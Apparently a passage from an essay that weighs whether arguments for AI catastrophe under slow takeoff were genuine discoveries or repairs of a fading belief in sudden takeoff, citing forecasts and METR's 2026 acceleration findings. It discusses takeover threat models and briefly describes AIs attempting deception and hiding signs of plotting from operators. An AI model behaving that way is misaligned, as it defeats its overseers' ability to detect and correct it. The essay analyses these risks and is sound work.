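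So the suspicion is wrong about who invented these arguments and when, but closer to the truth about when people relied on them. An argument can appear long before people rely on it, as the second row shows. Bostrom's essay described competition that squeezes humans out, but sixteen years later, when Clarke, Carlier and Schuett chose the five most prominent scenarios, this scenario was not among them. Few people seem to have relied much on the argument by then.

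The delay has innocent explanations. In 2014, Cotton-Barratt and Ord had advised safety researchers to concentrate on fast takeoff because few others would have time to help if it happened. The participant who remembered the talk of summer 2017 also thought that Christiano might only have been explaining in public what he had always believed, and Christiano's 2014 essay supports this. But Garfinkel saw no reason why somebody couldn't have written Christiano's case against fast takeoff in the mid-2000s, and he doubted that new evidence fully explained why so many people accepted it when they did. If he is right, fashion probably influenced both people's loss of confidence in a sudden takeoff and their interest in what might replace it.

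### Less confidence or new assumptions

Garfinkel (2018) had already made a case for scepticism in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk at a conference in London. In his answers in the 2020 thread, he objected to the classic argument on the grounds that an AI's goals and abilities develop together during training. Suppose developers train a cleaning robot to care only about removing dust. They will see the mistake when it ruins the furniture, probably before it can open a door and long before it could take over the world.

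He reasoned that a catastrophe could still happen only if training methods that look promising produced murderous AIs and nobody noticed until it was too late. He doubted both conditions, the second mainly because he expected continuous progress. Developers would train many systems of middling ability over several years, and he expected some of them to try deception and fail. He accepted that the risk would be higher in a more sudden takeoff.

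Garfinkel put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century at between 0.1% and 1%, about a tenth of his earlier estimate. He still thought this was high enough to justify a lot of work. He also didn't expect many misaligned AIs to hold one another in check, just as gorillas shouldn't count on wars between humans to protect them. He was optimistic about gradual progress because it would let people learn by trial and error, and he would lose that optimism if they couldn't learn that way.

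Wei Dai objected to the suggestion that nobody had noticed the problems with the classic arguments. He had written about several of these problems on LessWrong. He was pessimistic about AI for reasons the classic arguments mostly left out, so he did not need new reasons when belief in a sudden takeoff declined.

MacAskill had raised a worry similar to Garfinkel's in an earlier podcast interview. He said that many of the most prominent people were "no longer pushing the Bostrom arguments", and that the newer arguments had little in common with the old ones except their conclusion. Sammy Martin answered him in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* (2020). Martin thought people had lost some confidence in a jump in AI progress but had kept their basic assumptions.

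Martin argues that the classic case gives a sufficient condition for very fast progress: an AI better than people at everything relevant, including AI research, would improve itself quickly. The classic case does not cover the years before such an AI exists. Yudkowsky thought self-improvement would start abruptly, while Christiano thought weaker AIs would already be speeding up research by then. But Christiano also said in an interview that nearly everyone in the field agreed progress would have "probably exploded" by the time AI reached human level. Both could expect a superhuman AI to improve itself quickly if it were placed in a world with no other AIs.

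This answer works well for the growth of AI but less well for the harm that follows. In a forum discussion about five years after *Superintelligence* appeared, one participant observed that Christiano's influence-seeking AIs look somewhat like what Bostrom had in mind, but that Christiano's story about easily measured goals doesn't. The second story assumes that institutions can no longer correct themselves, a premise Yudkowsky had not used in 2008.

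Martin also agreed with Barnett that weaker AIs might supervise stronger ones if progress is gradual, but probably not across a large jump. Anyone who thinks this method might work should therefore consider AI less dangerous once they stop expecting a jump. Martin explains why people could still worry about AI after their expectations changed, but not why they should worry just as much.

### Telling a repair from a discovery

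People often find good arguments late, and even an argument invented to save a conclusion can still be correct. But the history helps readers decide how much weight to give an author's confidence. If authors would have found an argument for the same conclusion whatever the evidence, the fact that they found one gives readers little reason to believe the conclusion. Three kinds of evidence help to distinguish arguments invented to save a conclusion from real discoveries.

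An argument is more likely to have an independent motive, and less likely to be an attempt to save the conclusion, if somebody made it before the old premise came into doubt or if the person making it had never relied on that premise.

New predictions also count in an argument's favour. An argument based on a real discovery usually implies something new about the world that could turn out to be false, while one made to repair an old argument tends to fit whatever has already happened.

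The last is a willingness to lower the estimate of risk, and here the formula for total risk gives a fairly exact check. Suppose that in 2014 someone gave fast takeoff an 80% chance, and thought catastrophe 90% likely if takeoff was fast and 30% likely if it was slow. Their total was

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78

By 2020 they give fast takeoff only a 20% chance. If nothing else has changed, their total should now be 42%. If they still say 78%, they must have raised the risk of a slow takeoff from 30% to 75%. That could be reasonable, but they should be able to say what they learned about slow takeoffs in those six years. Garfinkel's estimate moved in the direction the formula predicts. Someone who always thought the two speeds equally dangerous could consistently keep the same total, so the check works only on people who once said a slow takeoff was safer.

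### Two arguments put to the test

The argument that competition will squeeze humans out does not seem to have been motivated by a wish to protect a fading belief in foom. Bostrom published his version in 2004, and ten years later he still thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one. Christiano's worry about automated firms dates from 2014, and he had never expected foom.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument makes new predictions that the older argument about a sudden takeover does not, though they are hard to test so far. It predicts that governments will become less responsive to citizens as AI supplies more of their revenue, which could prove false. It also predicts that people will sometimes prefer AI that weakens their judgment. Sharma and colleagues found some evidence of this in 2026, when users rated risky conversations more highly than others.

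Most of its supporters also claim less than the older argument did. Christiano thought failure was less likely than success. Arnold calls his bleak forecast a guess, and Kulveit and colleagues describe a "substantial" risk without giving a number. The argument therefore looks much more like something people discovered, or rediscovered, than an attempt to repair the older one.

The version of the critical-try argument that doesn't require a jump has a more mixed record. Yudkowsky still expected a fast takeoff in 2021, so he wasn't using the argument to replace a belief he had given up. But many of his readers had stopped expecting a fast takeoff, and he needed an answer for them. Some suspicion is also reasonable because he said in 2021 that everyone would die in a slow takeoff, a year before he published the fuller argument for that conclusion.

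Yudkowsky predicted that signs of plotting would appear in AIs and then vanish while the danger remained. But the signs would also vanish if the operators had fixed the problem. Only a way to examine an AI's aims directly could distinguish the two cases, so for now critics have little chance of proving the prediction wrong.

The argument is weakest on whether its proponents were willing to lower their estimates. Yudkowsky wrote in his list that a sharp gain in ability would make many problems arrive at once. His reasoning implies that a world without such a gain should be somewhat safer, yet in 2025 MIRI's leaders still put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively. Some of their colleagues made concessions when critics pressed them. Harms agreed that the book does not show that people are certain to die, and Bensinger retreated to the weaker claim that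 the risk is at least 10%.

The version of the argument that Harms and Bensinger defended seems largely to predate the change in expectations. Its central idea, that nobody can correct a fatal mistake, goes back at least to *Superintelligence* and applies whether takeoff is fast or slow. The claim that catastrophe is nearly certain looks like it was repaired after expectations changed, because it once relied on a sudden jump in capabilities and is now made just as strongly without one.

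### When forecasts sped up again

Expectations have since shifted back toward rapid progress. If people used the arguments about slow takeoff only to preserve the conclusion that AI would be catastrophic, they should now lose interest in those arguments.

In 2025, one researcher who still expected a sudden jump guessed that more than 95% of people working on AI safety expected a smooth path from existing models to superintelligence. More recently, expectations have changed about how steep that path is. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

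Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when one includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's own help with the research, and is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain it.

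The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, had been moving its predicted dates earlier all year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo now expected AI to replace human programmers in mid-2028 instead of late 2029. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the forecasts only slightly.

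METR's findings led to a much bigger revision. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI's help alone has made progress 1.7 times faster than it used to be. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model. They now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

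Most of this is about when takeoff starts. Replacing human researchers in 2027 instead of 2029 starts the process two years earlier but doesn't make it faster. The gap between the two milestones is a better indicator of speed, and Lifland and colleagues evidently think it could be less than a year.

None of this evidence shows a discontinuity. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* counts progress as discontinuous only if there is a step in ability or in its rate of change. METR's main figure compares the pace of progress in two periods, so it can't show whether the pace rose in one step or climbed steadily. In one run of their model, Lifland and colleagues assume that AI's help multiplied the pace by 1.2 in May 2026 and by 1.7 in November. A steep but steady rise of about 6% a month would produce that increase without a step.

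Individual models have been ahead of the trend, but not by much. By one estimate, Anthropic's Mythos Preview represented more than eight months of progress in two months, which would put it about half a year ahead. Christiano had estimated that AlphaZero was about ten years ahead of the trend in Go.

So far, AI progress looks more like Christiano's account of self-improvement than Yudkowsky's, since AI has sped up AI research modestly before any enormous speedup. But it is not the slow takeoff Christiano described, because world output shows no sign of doubling in four years, as one participant pointed out in a recent forum discussion. If AI far beyond human ability arrives soon, weaker AI will not yet have transformed the world, and by Christiano's economic test that would be a fast takeoff. Yudkowsky could then be right that growth stays ordinary until very late, even if he is wrong about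 a jump.

Faster research also does not necessarily mean greater danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In the formula for total risk, the new evidence raises P(F) but does not change P(C|F).

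Writers have responded in different ways, but none of the main ones has clearly dropped the claim that slow takeoff also leads to catastrophe. MIRI still makes the argument for both fast and slow takeoff. *The Problem* argues that AI as general as a human will probably lead quickly to superintelligence, and Yudkowsky argued in its comments that a slow rise would not save anyone. He defended the critical-try argument again in May 2026, when forecasts were already getting shorter.

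Others have combined the fast-takeoff and slow-takeoff arguments. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects very fast progress, but treats a takeover by AI as only one of many resulting challenges. The rest include a takeover by whichever humans control superintelligence, new weapons, and new competitive pressures. Earlier writers had described several of these dangers as unfolding over decades. The argument of Kulveit and colleagues is compatible with this combination, since it doesn't require slow progress.

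In 2019, Kokotajlo argued that one project could dominate the world even after a soft takeoff. The November post he wrote with Lifland and others stresses recursive self-improvement, a mechanism from the 2008 debate. They worry mainly that a company will use a misaligned AI researcher for this purpose, which would leave people in "an extremely bad position". They add that China could probably steal the training recipe. The emphasis has changed, but the post is compatible with everything he wrote in 2019, when he had accepted a soft takeoff only for the sake of argument.

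The pattern is weak evidence against the idea that the slow-takeoff argument was added later to save the conclusion. It is weak partly because METR's report is only a month old, and partly because someone determined to predict catastrophe would keep every available argument. People's estimates of the probability of catastrophe would be better evidence. Those who lowered their estimates when they came to expect gradual progress now have a reason to raise them again, and those whose estimates never fell should be able to explain why this evidence makes so little difference to them.
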